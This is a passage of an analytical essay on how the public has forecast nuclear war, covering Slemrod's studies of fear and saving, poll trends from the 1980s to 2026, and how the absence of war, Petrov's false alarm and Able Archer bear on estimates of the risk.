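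That isn't necessarily a mistake, because many people may have thought the danger would pass if the powers got through the next few years. The dates of the polls also distort the comparison. Pollsters often asked about the next ten years during the Korean War, when expectations of war were high, but never asked about the next 25 years then. Once Mueller adjusted for the Korean War and for international tension, extending the period from ten years to 25 added about 15 points instead of 10.

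The same adjustment cuts the shortfall in the lifetime figure from nine points to four, and a difference that small could reflect the respondents' ages. Giving a lower chance for a lifetime than for 25 years would be a contradiction for most young adults, who could expect to live longer than that, but not for older respondents, who could not.

The answers about the next six months are harder to defend. On average, about one American in seven expected a world war within that time, including in years when no crisis was under way. Some may have meant only that war could break out at any time. Others may have said yes because they expected war sooner or later and paid little attention to the six-month limit.

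### Why save for a future that might not come?

The economist Slemrod proposed in a 1982 paper that if people believed what they told pollsters, they should have been less willing to save. People save largely for their old age and for their heirs, and the money would be worthless if a war killed them and their heirs. Businesses would also have less reason to build factories that a war might destroy.

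His argument uses the standard economic model of saving, in which people divide their spending over time to get the most satisfaction, or utility, that they can expect. In its simplest form, life has two periods of about thirty years each:

expected utility = U(C₁) + β(1 − p)U(C₂)

C₁ and C₂ are the amounts a person spends in the first and second periods, and U is the utility of that spending. β is a number below 1 that represents ordinary impatience, and p is the chance that a nuclear war kills the person before the second period. Because β is multiplied by 1 − p, a higher risk of war has the same effect as greater impatience: future spending counts for less, so the person spends more now.

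In a numerical example, Slemrod set β at 0.75 and assumed people receive 80 percent of their lifetime resources in the first period. If each doubling of spending adds the same amount of utility, a person who sees no risk of war saves about 29 percent of first-period income, while a person who sees a one-in-five chance saves about 22 percent. People who are less willing to shift spending from one period to another would respond less. Across the cases he tried, the estimated fall in saving ranged from about 0.4 to 6 percentage points.

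In the model, war kills the saver and any heirs. Someone who expected to survive might save more to get through the disorder afterwards, or spend the money on a shelter. The model therefore applies best to people who thought nuclear war would kill them, as most Americans did by 1983.

### The Clock and the American saving rate

To test the idea, Slemrod compared the American private saving rate from 1948 to 1979 with the Doomsday Clock, which he used as a measure of informed opinion about the danger of nuclear war. He controlled for changes in income, wealth and unemployment, and found that a move from twelve minutes before midnight to two was associated with a fall of 1.7 percentage points in the saving rate. That is a large effect, because the rate averaged 10.2 percent and was usually within a point or two of that.

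However, the editors moved the Clock's hand only eight times in those 32 years. The saving rate also changed slowly, and two slow-moving series can easily rise and fall together by chance. Both were high in the mid-1960s, but those years differed from others in many other ways. The two also matched poorly over the longer run, as Americans saved no more in the 1970s than in the 1950s, although the Clock stood much farther from midnight.

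Slemrod suggested that nuclear war had become less likely by the 1970s but more destructive, so he built another measure that multiplied the danger shown by the Clock by the size of the Soviet nuclear arsenal. He arbitrarily chose 17 minutes to midnight as the setting that meant no danger. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists set the Clock to 17 minutes in 1991, when thousands of missiles remained in place. Using the Clock alone, a move from nine minutes to four implied a fall in the saving rate of about 0.8 points. Including the arsenal increased the implied fall to 3.9 points.

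A more basic problem with using the Clock is that a household's saving should depend on its own expectations, not on informed opinion. Americans' expectations of a world war fell steeply between 1951 and 1959, while the Clock moved closer to midnight, from three minutes to two. This contradicts Slemrod's assumption that public opinion would follow informed opinion closely. Russett et al. (1994), in *Did Americans Expectations of Nuclear-War Reduce Their Savings*, treat the Clock as a measure of elite rather than public expectations.

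Slemrod did not claim to have settled the matter. Patric Hendershott and Joseph Peek later also found, using several definitions of saving, that fear of war tended to reduce American saving. But Bruce Russett and Miles Lackey looked at several advanced countries and found no consistent link between their saving rates and fear of war.

### Twenty countries

Americans stood out both for expecting nuclear war and for saving little, according to a grant summary on Grantome for a project on the subject. In his 1988 paper, Slemrod asked whether the same pattern held across 20 industrial countries between 1981 and 1984. He used the share of people in each country who put the chance of a world war within ten years at 50 percent or more. This improved on the Clock because it measured what the public said.

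Countries where this share was ten points higher had saving rates about 2.5 percentage points lower. The difference grew to 4.1 points when he controlled for economic growth, the age of the population, state pensions and how many older men still worked. It remained when he left out the United States.

The result depends on how much weight each country gets. Slemrod gave larger countries more weight because the saving rates of small ones tend to vary more for unrelated reasons. This is sensible, and it keeps Luxembourg, with its unusually high saving rate of 34.5 percent, from dominating the analysis. When he weighted every country equally, the estimated effect fell by almost half, to 2.2 points, and was no longer statistically significant.

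Twenty countries are also very few for an analysis with six explanatory factors. Countries differ in their tax rules, ease of borrowing, house prices and saving habits, and any of these could happen to correlate with their expectations of war. Individual countries do not fit the pattern consistently. In the early 1980s Swedes saved about as little as Americans, at just under 10 percent, though 30 percent of Swedes and 55 percent of Americans gave even odds or worse. During the years that Slemrod analysed, 38 percent of Japanese gave such a high answer, the sixth highest share of the 20 countries, yet they saved twice as much as Americans. Japan fits the pattern of calm people saving a lot if one uses the 1986 poll instead, in which the figure was only 15 percent.

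The effect also seems too large. If a tenth of a country's people came to think a world war likely while everyone else's views stayed the same, that tenth would have to cut their saving by 41 percent of their income for national saving to fall by 4.1 percent of income. If they had been saving 15 percent, they would now be spending 26 percent more than they earned. Other people's fears would probably rise too, so the drop in saving would be spread across more people. Even so, an effect of this size suggests that part of it came from other differences between countries that the poll answers happened to track.

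### The savers and the fearful

Data on individuals avoid most of these difficulties, because people in the same country face the same tax rules and banks. Russett and Lackey found in an American election survey that, among people who saved at all, those with a greater fear of nuclear war saved less.

Russett and Slemrod then ran their own telephone surveys in April and October 1990, reported in *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*. People who thought nuclear war more likely were less likely to be saving and more likely to be drawing down their savings. They also tended to have smaller increases in saving and less ambitious plans to save. These links held after Russett and Slemrod controlled for many demographic, economic and psychological characteristics.

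This is the best evidence that people's answers about nuclear war were related to how they lived. But it comes from comparing different people at one time, so it can't establish that fear of war changed anyone's saving. People who were short of money may have felt less secure about everything, including the chance of war. By 1990 the Berlin Wall had opened and most Americans had become more optimistic, so those who still thought nuclear war likely may have been unusual in other ways.

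The most obvious alternative explanation is general pessimism. In the late 1940s, the survey researcher Paul Sheatsley noticed that people who expected a depression tended to expect a world war too, and he concluded that some people "just naturally expect the occurrence of unhappy events".

But pessimists would not necessarily save less. Someone who expects a depression has good reason to save in case they lose their job, so gloom about the economy should have weakened the link that Russett and Slemrod found. A sense of helplessness would explain the link better, because people who feel that nothing they do will make much difference may see little point in saving or in hoping for peace. Controlling for psychological characteristics, as the 1990 analysis did, should have removed some of this effect, but a few telephone questions are unlikely to have captured all of it.

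### Money as a test of sincerity

Telling an interviewer that nuclear war is likely has no consequences for the respondent, but saving too little may leave them poor in old age. Household saving is also private, so saving less doesn't advertise a cause. People who gave high answers only to express an attitude would therefore have had little reason to save less. The lower saving in the 1990 surveys is evidence against that explanation, at least for some respondents.

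Saving is a fairer test of sincerity than political activity. People who expect war may avoid political activity only because they doubt it will help, but they can spend more and save less without anyone else's cooperation.

Data on saving are less good at distinguishing a considered judgement from dread. Loewenstein and colleagues argued that when feelings conflict with what people think likely, the feelings often drive behaviour. Someone who thought war improbable but could not stop picturing it might also have preferred to spend the money now. So a link between saving and stated fear suggests that the answers reflected something real in people's minds, but doesn't show whether it was judgement or dread.

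Someone whose saving didn't visibly change wasn't necessarily insincere either. The average answer in Pittsburgh implied an annual risk of only about 1 percent, which in the model makes next year's spending count for about 1 percent less. Slemrod cites a study of household appliances which found that buyers behaved as if money a year away was worth about 20 percent less. An extra 1 percent would hardly show next to that. He thought fear of war might help explain such impatience, but to account for all of it, people would have had to put the chance of war within ten years at about 84 percent. Very few Americans can have been that certain.

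Acting on a forecast doesn't make it more accurate either. In the anchoring experiments, people who stood to earn money from a correct answer were still swayed by an irrelevant number, so having something at stake did not improve their estimates. A couple who stopped saving for retirement in 1983 because they expected a nuclear war put their own finances at risk. But the chance of war depended on leaders and military officers in Washington and Moscow, and the couple's decision was not evidence of what those people would do.

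## Why did expectations fall after 1989 while arsenals stayed large?

Most of the fall in forecasts had happened by 1989, when nuclear arsenals were still close to their largest. Far fewer Americans expected a world war by then than in 1983, and Western Europeans had grown calmer earlier. Teenagers' worry about nuclear war and the number of warheads both fell mainly in the 1990s.

People seem to have judged the chance of nuclear war mostly by whether the superpowers were likely to fight, and evidently not by the number of weapons. That was reasonable, but it was a poor guide to the danger of war by accident.

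### Forecasts fell before worry did

Gallup's question about whether the United States would get into a nuclear war within ten years allows the best comparison across the period. Moore lists three readings.

| Date | Likely | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| April 1982 | 48% | 45% |
| 1991 | 28% | 69% |
| June 1998 | 37% | 61% |

Three readings can't show when opinion on nuclear war changed, but Gallup's question about a world war helps date the decline. In the early 1980s, the two questions gave similar results: 48 percent thought nuclear war likely, and 52 percent gave a world war at least even odds. The results were close again later, at 29 percent for a world war in 1989 and 28 percent for nuclear war in 1991. If they also stayed close in between, expectations of nuclear war barely fell after 1989. The Berlin Wall opened only in November of that year, so most of the decline probably came before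 it opened.

Between 1991 and June 1998, the share of respondents who thought nuclear war likely rose by nine points, more than sampling error can easily explain. India and Pakistan had tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. Moore's headline says the tests had little effect on public opinion, but with no poll in the seven years before June 1998, the rise could have come from the tests or from something else in that period.

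Worry followed a different pattern. The Sourcebook of Criminal Justice Statistics' *High school seniors reporting that they worry about selected social problems* (1996) continues the Monitoring the Future series. It gives the share of American seniors who worried about each problem "often" or "sometimes".

| Class of | Nuclear war | Pollution | Crime and violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 69.4% | 49.1% | 83.9% |
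| 1986 | 69.1% | 44.2% | 79.4% |
| 1987 | 58.3% | 45.2% | 81.9% |
| 1989 | 52.4% | 55.9% | 86.3% |
| 1991 | 41.5% | 72.1% | 88.1% |
| 1993 | 28.8% | 72.8% | 90.8% |
| 1995 | 20.0% | 63.6% | 90.2% |
| 1996 | 21.6% | 62.9% | 90.1% |

The seniors answered each spring, so the class of 1989 answered months before the Berlin Wall opened. Only a little over a third of the decline between 1984 and 1996 had happened by that survey. The largest one-year drop, almost 11 points, came between 1986 and 1987, before Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty.

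The seniors worried more about pollution, crime and race relations in the early 1990s than they had in the mid-1980s, so they had not become more carefree in general. Because they rated each problem separately, rating one higher did not require rating another lower.

Some of the difference in timing may be due to age, since adults made the forecasts and teenagers reported the worry. Each senior class is also a new group of people. The class of 1995 was about 12 years old when the Wall opened, so the later classes in the decline included many teenagers who had never worried much about nuclear war, as well as any who had stopped worrying.

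### From 70,000 warheads to 12,000

The world had about 70,300 nuclear warheads at the peak in 1986 and about 12,187 at the beginning of 2026. These estimates come from the Federation of American Scientists' *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025, since updated). They are uncertain because most nuclear states keep their numbers secret.

The total number of nuclear warheads has fallen by 83 percent, with the vast majority of the reduction in the 1990s. Forecasts had started to fall much earlier. In Western Europe they fell steeply between 1980 and 1986, while the world's arsenals grew to their peak.

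The remaining weapons could still cause a catastrophe. About 9,745 are in military stockpiles, and roughly 2,100 of those are on high alert. The United States and Russia own 86 percent of the total. A smaller arsenal would probably make a nuclear war less destructive, but pollsters asked how likely one was.

### Weapons and the will to use them

A deliberate nuclear war starts only if a government decides to use its weapons, so the chance of one depends on how hostile governments are as well as on what weapons they have. Americans seem to have seen it this way. In 1998 Gallup asked them whether various countries' possession of nuclear weapons would pose a serious threat to world peace. Only 13 percent said so of Britain, which had nuclear weapons, but 89 percent said so of Iraq and 83 percent of Iran, neither of which had any. The figure for Russia, which had one of the two largest arsenals,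 was 48 percent.

In a 1999 survey for Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, Americans rated the nuclear threat from China at 6.3 on a scale from 0 to 10 and the threat from Russia at 5.1 (Herron, Jenkins-Smith and Hughes, 2000, *Mass and Elite Views on Nuclear Security*). Russia had far more warheads than China at the time, and it still has nearly nine times as many.

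These ratings don't prove that people reasoned carefully about intentions, because someone who simply disliked Iraq and liked Britain would have given the same answers. But hostile governments are also the most likely to start a war, so dislike and good judgement would often have led to the same ratings.

The risk of nuclear war can fall a long way even if no weapons are removed. Hellman's figures are a 2 percent chance of a major crisis each year and a 10 percent chance that a crisis turns nuclear, which together give an annual risk of 0.2 percent. If better relations made crises ten times rarer, the annual risk would fall to 0.02 percent. The missiles, alert procedures and war plans would be unchanged, so any crisis that did occur would be as dangerous as before.

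Before: 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002, or 0.2 percent a year

After: 0.002 × 0.10 = 0.0002, or 0.02 percent a year

The chance of nuclear war over ten years falls from about 2 percent to about 0.2 percent with every warhead still in place. Anyone who thought in the late 1980s that crises had become much rarer would have been right to lower their forecast. But this safety can be lost within months if relations sour, and the next crisis would then be as dangerous as one in 1983.

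Expectations in the polls fell much less than the risk does in this example. If everyone had cut their estimate tenfold, no one's estimate could have been above 10 percent. Yet in 1991, 28 percent of Americans called nuclear war within ten years likely. Those people had either cut their estimates much less or were not thinking in percentages.

Better relations also can't explain the whole decline in Western Europe. Most of it came between 1980 and 1982, when relations between the superpowers were bad. The invasion of Afghanistan had alarmed many people, who may have calmed down when it did not lead to a wider war. That would also have been a reasonable response to events, though not to better relations.

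### Did people forget about accidents?

A false alarm could start a war even if neither side wanted one. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of this happening outside a crisis is 0.05 percent a year and that better relations do not change it. Adding it to the earlier figures gives:

Before: 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25 percent a year

After: 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.07 percent a year

The total risk now falls by 72 percent instead of 90. False alarms make up 20 percent of it at first and about 71 percent afterwards. Someone who watched only relations between Washington and Moscow would notice that the risk had fallen but miss most of the risk that remained. In practice, better relations probably make false alarms less dangerous too, because an officer who does not expect an attack has more reason to doubt a warning.

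If people stopped fearing nuclear war mainly because it had dropped out of the news, they may have neglected the dangers of the weapons that remained. Herron and his colleagues surveyed American adults by telephone in 1993, 1995, 1997 and 1999, with between 1,301 and 2,490 respondents each year. They asked people to rate seven risks from the United States' own nuclear weapons on a scale from 0 to 10. Five were the risks of making, moving, storing and dismantling the weapons and of storing leftover radioactive material. The other two were use of a weapon without the president's permission and an accidental nuclear explosion.

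The average rating of these risks fell from 6.1 in 1993 to 5.7 in 1995 and 5.1 in 1997, then rose to 5.4 in 1999. When an interviewer raised the subject, people still rated the risks above the middle of the scale, so they had not come to think the weapons were safe, even if they seldom thought about them. Part of the fall was justified, since a smaller arsenal leaves fewer weapons to store and guard. But the average combines unauthorised use with hazards such as radioactive waste, and none of the seven questions was about false alarms.

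Herron and colleagues also averaged the answers to six questions about dangers from abroad, covering nuclear war, the spread of nuclear weapons and nuclear terrorism. The average declined slightly between 1993 and 1997, then rose above its 1993 level in 1999. They could not say why it rose, but their discussion groups pointed to the Indian and Pakistani nuclear tests and to the government's preparations for terrorist attacks.

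The ratings of American weapons and of foreign dangers therefore fell and then rose together. An Indian nuclear test does not make weapons stored in America less safe, so a general feeling about nuclear weapons could have influenced both ratings, as the affect heuristic predicts. But four surveys are too few to show this with any confidence, and American weapons may instead have seemed riskier to people who thought their country was more likely to need them.

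The public did not look back on the Cold War as an especially dangerous time. In a 1999 survey, 45 percent said international security had improved since the Cold War and 33 percent said it had got worse. The headline of Sandia National Laboratories' press release on the survey, *Citizens believe world is more dangerous today than during Cold War*, contradicts these results. More people also thought American security had improved than thought it had declined, by 50 to 32 percent. But a third of respondents felt less secure than in the Cold War, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people had simply forgotten the danger.

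Americans also rated their nuclear arsenal as increasingly important between 1993 and 1999, although Herron and his colleagues had expected them to value it less once the Soviet Union was gone. But respondents did not want a large arsenal, and if Russia made matching cuts, the median respondent would have accepted 1,500 to 2,000 American warheads. About one in five preferred none.

Lack of attention explains the fall in worry better than it explains the fall in forecasts. Worry kept declining for years after the Soviet Union collapsed, as students paid more attention to other problems, but the forecasts had fallen years earlier.

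### Were they answering about the Soviet Union?

An American who heard "nuclear war" in 1982 probably pictured a Soviet attack. Perhaps the polls had been measuring opinion about Soviet-American relations, and expectations of nuclear war fell because the rivalry ended.

The seniors' worry is consistent with this. The United States fought a war against Iraq in early 1991. That spring, more seniors worried about energy shortages than a year before, but the share who worried about nuclear war kept falling. Many seniors apparently saw little connection between fighting in the Persian Gulf and nuclear war.

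By 1998, most adults thought that some other countries were likely to use nuclear weapons against each other within ten years, but that the United States was unlikely to be involved. Sixty-six percent said other countries' nuclear weapons seriously threatened world peace, but only 41 percent said they threatened American security. The share who expected American involvement had risen since 1991, even though the Soviet Union no longer existed.

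In the early 1980s, most of the United States' risk of nuclear war probably came from its relations with Moscow, so it was sensible for respondents to answer with those relations in mind. This shortcut is a mistake only when the danger comes from somewhere else, such as a false alarm or a new nuclear power.

### The return of concern

Americans' expectation of war within ten years fell in the 1980s, but their longer-range expectations do not look much brighter in 2010 than they did early in the Cold War. In Pew Research Center's *World War III and Nuclear Terrorism* (2010), 58 percent expected another world war by 2050, and 53 percent expected terrorists to attack the United States with a nuclear weapon. The 58 percent is close to the 63 percent in Mueller's early Cold War polls who expected a world war in their lifetimes, though the questions differ.

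Some concern about nuclear war had returned before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. In a Rasmussen Reports poll taken during tensions with North Korea and Russia, 57 percent of likely voters thought nuclear war likely before 2100 (*57% Say Nuclear War Likely This Century*). Kause and colleagues trace the decline of arms control to 2001, when the United States announced its withdrawal from the treaty that limited missile defences. They think perceived risk rose substantially again after the war in Ukraine began, but they cite the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists for this rather than an opinion poll.

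Polls show alarm after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that 71 percent of Americans were concerned about a Russian nuclear attack on the United States, up from 60 percent a year earlier. The survey partnership AP-NORC (2026) found that 71 percent of Americans in March 2022 thought the invasion had increased the possibility of someone using nuclear weapons.

AP-NORC also surveyed people days before the invasion and again a month later. The share who were extremely or very concerned about North Korea's nuclear programme rose from 45 to 51 percent, and the share for Iran's rose from 43 to 48. Fear of Russia may have spread to these other nuclear dangers, as the bad mood did in Johnson and Tversky's experiment. But both changes are small, and sampling error could account for much of them. North Korea was also testing missiles at the time, which may have raised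 concern.

Four years later, with the war still going on, fewer Americans were concerned that Russia would use nuclear weapons. The table gives the share who were extremely or very concerned, by target.

| Target | March 2022 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 61% | 43% |
| Other countries in Europe | 50% | 32% |
| The United States | 45% | 36% |
| Where the respondent lives | 31% | 26% |

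The share who thought the war had made nuclear use more likely also fell, from 71 to 49 percent, although AP-NORC changed "invasion" to "war" in the question.

Arms control had weakened in the meantime. The New START treaty expired on 5 February 2026, two weeks before the second survey. The number of warheads available for use had risen for nine years in a row, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026). As in the early 1980s, public concern fell while the number of weapons grew.

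They did not necessarily approve of these developments. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Americans Across Party Lines Want the U.S. to Keep Nuclear Limits* reports a poll of 1,000 registered voters in which 91 percent wanted a new agreement with Russia to keep or lower the limits.

Russia had fought for four years without using a nuclear weapon, so people had some reason to think it less willing to use one than they had feared. They may also have grown used to the war as it received less attention. Two surveys four years apart are not enough to tell these explanations apart. Concern fell more for Ukraine and the rest of Europe than for respondents' own areas, but respondents were also less concerned about their own areas to begin with.

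General pessimism about nuclear war has lasted longer than the alarm about Russia. In the YouGov poll of autumn 2025, 46 percent of Americans thought the United States likely to get into a nuclear war within ten years, and 37 percent thought it not very likely or not at all likely. The 46 percent is two points from Gallup's figure for 1982, when the world had several times as many warheads. YouGov uses an online panel of volunteers and Gallup a random sample, so that gap is too small to interpret, but 46 percent is well above the 28 percent of 1991. In the same YouGov poll, 65 percent were concerned about personally experiencing a nuclear war, nearly as many as the 69 percent in March 2022.

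Expectations of a world war have been rising too. *Nearly 2 in 3 Americans see next world war on horizon*, by Van Wassbergen, reports that 63 percent of likely voters told Emerson College in March 2026 that one was likely within four years, up from 55 percent a year before. The United States and Israel had attacked Iran less than a month earlier. A Politico poll found that the share of people expecting a world war within five years had already risen between 2025 and February 2026, before the attack, from 38 to 46 percent in the United States and from 30 to 43 percent in Britain. The Russian state news agency TASS reported those figures, but Polskie Radio also reports a sharp rise.

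In the Emerson poll, 75 percent of voters under 50 expected a world war, compared with 54 percent of those over 50. The question covered the same four years for everyone, so younger people's longer life expectancy cannot explain the gap. Older voters remember the Cold War, and some may have learned from it that a widely expected war might not happen. The gap may also reflect differences in politics or in the news each group follows.

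The clearest change since the 1980s is the gap between the parties. Fiske found that beliefs about nuclear war varied little with ideology, but in the 2025 YouGov poll 57 percent of Democrats and 37 percent of Republicans thought nuclear war likely. In the same poll, 71 percent of Democrats and 37 percent of Republicans said the chance had grown over the previous ten years.

In January 2023, when Joe Biden was president, a poll asked Americans whether the chance of nuclear war had grown over the previous five years. Of the 24 groups compared, people who had voted for Donald Trump were the most likely to say it had, at 50 percent, according to The Washington Times (2023). Trump was president by the time of the YouGov poll, in which 88 percent of Democrats and 8 percent of Republicans had little or no confidence in his decisions about nuclear weapons.

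A president can order a nuclear strike, so people who think theirs is reckless have reason to raise their estimates. Some may also have given a high number to express their opinion of him. Many of today's answers therefore depend on what respondents think of their own president as well as of Russia.

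## What does the absence of nuclear war show about the estimates?

No nuclear war broke out in the ten years after 1983, or in the 43 years to 2026. This counts against people who were nearly sure of war within a decade. But it barely helps distinguish an annual risk of 1 percent, which the average answer in Pittsburgh implied, from one of 0.1 percent.

### Which forecasts have come due?

The periods covered by the ten-year forecasts of the early 1980s have all ended. Gallup asked Americans in April 1982 about nuclear war within ten years, a period that ended in April 1992. Western Europeans who answered Eurobarometer in 1983 were forecasting up to 1993. There was no nuclear war or world war in either period.

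Predictions of nuclear war within a person's lifetime could still come true. The high school seniors of 1982 are now about 62, and many of them will live for another twenty or thirty years. But of the Harvard students who expected nuclear war in their lifetimes, nine in ten thought it would come within 25 years, and that period ended in 2006 without one.

A teenager who said in 1982 that they often worried about nuclear war was describing a feeling, so the absence of war doesn't prove them wrong. An answer such as "fairly likely" can turn out wrong, but nobody can say by how much without knowing what percentage the respondent had in mind.

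For a percentage, the usual measure of error is the Brier score, which forecasters first used for the weather. It is the squared difference between the stated probability, p, and the outcome, o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (p − o)²

A lower score is better. Since there was no nuclear war, an estimate of 0.5 scores 0.25, an estimate of 0.1 scores 0.01, and an estimate of 0.9 scores 0.81. If war had broken out, the estimate of 0.1 would have scored 0.81.

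The people who told Eurobarometer that there was no danger of a world war get a perfect score of zero, but that doesn't mean they judged the danger best. Suppose the true chance of war over the decade was 30 percent. Over many such decades, a person who always said 30 percent would average 0.21, which is better than the 0.30 average of a person who always said zero. In any single decade, though, the person who said zero would have a 70 percent chance of getting the better score.

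Asking more people doesn't solve this problem. A weather forecaster who gives a chance of rain every day for three years can check the forecasts against about a thousand days, some wet and some dry. Eurobarometer questioned more than 10,000 people in some years, but they were all forecasting the same event, so their answers can be checked against only one outcome. Repeating the survey hardly helps either, because the ten-year periods it asked about overlap. The eight surveys from 1980 to 1987 cover just 17 years in total.

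### Forty-three years of peace

Even a single history without nuclear war can make some estimates look less plausible than others. To test an estimate, we calculate how likely it was that no nuclear war would happen if the estimate was right. In the table, we assume that the annual risk stayed the same from 1983 to 2026.

| Annual risk | Forecast that implies it | Chance of 10 years of peace | Chance of 43 years of peace |
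|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | About 4% over 40 years | 99% | 96% |
| 1% | One-third over 40 years (Pittsburgh average) | 90% | 65% |
| 3.8% | 32% over 10 years (Western European average, 1983) | 68% | 19% |
| 6.7% | Even odds over 10 years | 50% | 5% |

Peace was likely at either annual risk of nuclear war. It had a 96 percent chance if the risk was 0.1 percent and a 65 percent chance if it was 1 percent, so it favours the lower figure by only about 1.5 to 1. Someone who first thought the two figures equally plausible would now give the lower one about a 60 percent chance of being right. If we count from 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, the peace has lasted 77 years and favours the lower figure by about 2 to 1. It would have to last about 330 years to favour it by 20 to 1.

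The evidence against even odds per decade looks much stronger, at about 19 to 1 in favour of 0.1 percent a year. But that ratio comes from extending a ten-year forecast made in 1983 to 43 years. Over the ten years the forecast covered, the evidence against it is only about 2 to 1. People who said 90 percent did much worse, because they had given peace only a one-in-ten chance.

How much the absence of nuclear war should lower an estimate also depends on how firm the estimate was. In *What Are the Odds?*, Lundgren (2013) gave equal weight to Kennedy's and Bundy's recollections of the Cuban missile crisis, which put the chance that it would lead to nuclear war at 21.3 percent. He then used Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, to account for the crisis ending without a major attack or a nuclear war, which lowered his estimate to 11.5 percent.

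One peaceful ending nearly halved the figure because Lundgren treated his starting estimate as very uncertain. If we assume instead that either Kennedy or Bundy was exactly right, and that each was equally likely to be, the same ending lowers the estimate only from 21 to about 16 percent.

### The false alarm of September 1983

We might learn more from near misses than from the absence of nuclear war alone. If the world often came close to nuclear war, the risk may have been high, and we may have been lucky to avoid it. But it is hard to judge how close each incident came.

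Lundgren cites Alan Phillips, a radiologist who campaigned to abolish nuclear weapons. Phillips listed twenty mishaps on the American side that might have started a nuclear war and guessed that the Soviet side had about as many. He speculated that each might have had a 1 percent chance of causing a war, or even 10 percent. With forty mishaps, the chance of avoiding war would be 67 percent at 1 percent each, but only 1.5 percent at 10 percent each. The absence of nuclear war is therefore strong evidence that the typical mishap had much less than a 10 percent chance of causing one.

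The best-known false alarm came on 26 September 1983, when Soviet early-warning satellites reported five American missiles approaching. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty in a bunker south of Moscow, had no hard evidence that the alarm was false, but he told his superiors that it was. The warning system was new, and he thought it illogical for the United States to attack with only five missiles. The Soviet authorities later found that sunlight had set off the satellites' sensors. Petrov could not have launched missiles himself, since his job was to report what the satellites showed.

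This incident affects Lundgren's results more than any other. He counts it as the only known mishap that the military mistook for an attack. He puts the chance of a nuclear war caused by a mishap during the Cold War at 34.9 percent, which drops to 14.6 percent without the incident. Adding the risk from international crises brings his total for the Cold War to 44.3 percent, or 1.3 percent a year. Without the incident, that total would be about 27 percent, or 0.7 percent a year.

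But it is doubtful that anyone in command made the mistake. Petrov rejected the alarm, and according to Miles in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, the General Staff in Moscow accepted his conclusion straight away. Lundgren recognises the ambiguity but counts the incident as a mistake because he thinks Soviet procedures required Petrov to report the alarm as real. Miles draws nearly the opposite conclusion, that commanders who truly feared a surprise attack would have questioned such a quick dismissal.

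The danger also depends on what Soviet leaders would have done if Petrov had reported an attack. According to the National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified documents, a CIA report described a Soviet doctrine of launching missiles on warning of an attack. Other specialists believe that Soviet forces planned to absorb a first strike and then retaliate. If they are right, a mistaken report from Petrov would have been much less likely to start a war.

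### What happened during Able Archer?

Able Archer, the NATO command exercise of November 1983, rehearsed the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, an independent panel, reviewed how the Soviet Union had reacted. The board drew on hundreds of documents and more than 75 interviews with American and British officials, and concluded that the United States might have unintentionally put its relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". Jones, Blanton and Harper (2015) published the review in *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* after a twelve-year effort to have it released.

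The board had found unusual military activity. Soviet forces flew more than 36 intelligence missions, suspended other flights from 4 to 10 November and moved nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage to their units. American intelligence also learned that Soviet commanders had ordered fighter-bomber units in East Germany to arm some of their aircraft and keep them at 30 minutes' readiness.

Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe, saw part of this evidence at the time and advised against raising the American alert level. The board called the decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed". In a memorandum reproduced in the *Editorial Note* to a volume of the State Department's official history, Perroots wrote that he was not sure what he would have advised if he had known what he learned later.

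Miles argues from Warsaw Pact archives that Soviet leaders never thought an attack was coming. East German and Czechoslovak military reports described Able Archer as an exercise, and an East German spy at NATO headquarters saw no sign of preparations for war. At its first meeting afterwards, on 15 November, the Politburo, the Soviet Union's highest decision-making body, discussed only domestic matters. Miles also says that the alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise moved to simulated nuclear strikes. Commanders who feared that the exercise was cover for a real attack would be unlikely to have ended the alert then.

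In much of their disagreement, the board and Miles are describing different people. The board's best evidence concerns Soviet air units, while Miles is most convincing on the political leadership. Air units could have prepared for nuclear war while the Politburo discussed other things. Perroots worried about an escalation in which one side's alert provoked the other, and that could have happened even if Soviet leaders did not expect an attack at the start.

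Miles has the stronger case on whether Soviet leaders considered striking first, since the board interviewed no Soviet officials. But the KGB's archives have never been generally open to scholars, and the flight suspension lasted until 10 November, which does not quite match an alert that ended on the 9th. The *Editorial Note* concludes that the reasons for the Soviet reaction remain unclear. The American record has also become harder to consult. In 2025 the National Security Archive reported that the State Department had removed the 15 pages containing this material from its official history.

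Leaving out Able Archer only lowers Lundgren's estimate of the chance of a war caused by a mishap from 34.9 percent to 33.2 percent. He counts the exercise as three occasions for a fatal mistake. Omitting them removes three chances of disaster but also three examples of people avoiding one, and the two effects nearly cancel.

Many near misses can be read as evidence of either luck or good judgement. Chatham House, the London policy institute, concludes that the world has been lucky, because individuals prevented the use of nuclear weapons several times, often by disobeying protocol. Tertrais (2017), in *"On the brink"—really?*, examined 37 alleged crises and 12 technical incidents and found that the people in charge were nearly always prudent. Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, suggests that the last real threat of thermonuclear war was the Cuban missile crisis. When an officer breaks procedure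 by disregarding an alarm, that is evidence both that the procedure was dangerous and that officers use their judgement.

Bennett points out that any list of close calls is also incomplete and biased, because governments keep some secret. Discovering more would not necessarily raise the estimated risk, since those close calls also ended without war.

People who answered Eurobarometer in October 1983 did not know about Petrov. Scouras argues that the accidents and false alarms of the Cold War were probably more likely to lead to nuclear use than the deliberate attack leaders were preparing for. If so, some people who gave high estimates may have been right about the level of risk while thinking of the wrong danger.

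### Can survivors learn from having survived?

Everyone who checks these forecasts has survived. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that this distorts estimates of the risk from some natural disasters, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. A disaster that killed every observer could not appear in any observer's past, so the paper argues that the historical record makes such disasters seem rarer than they are.

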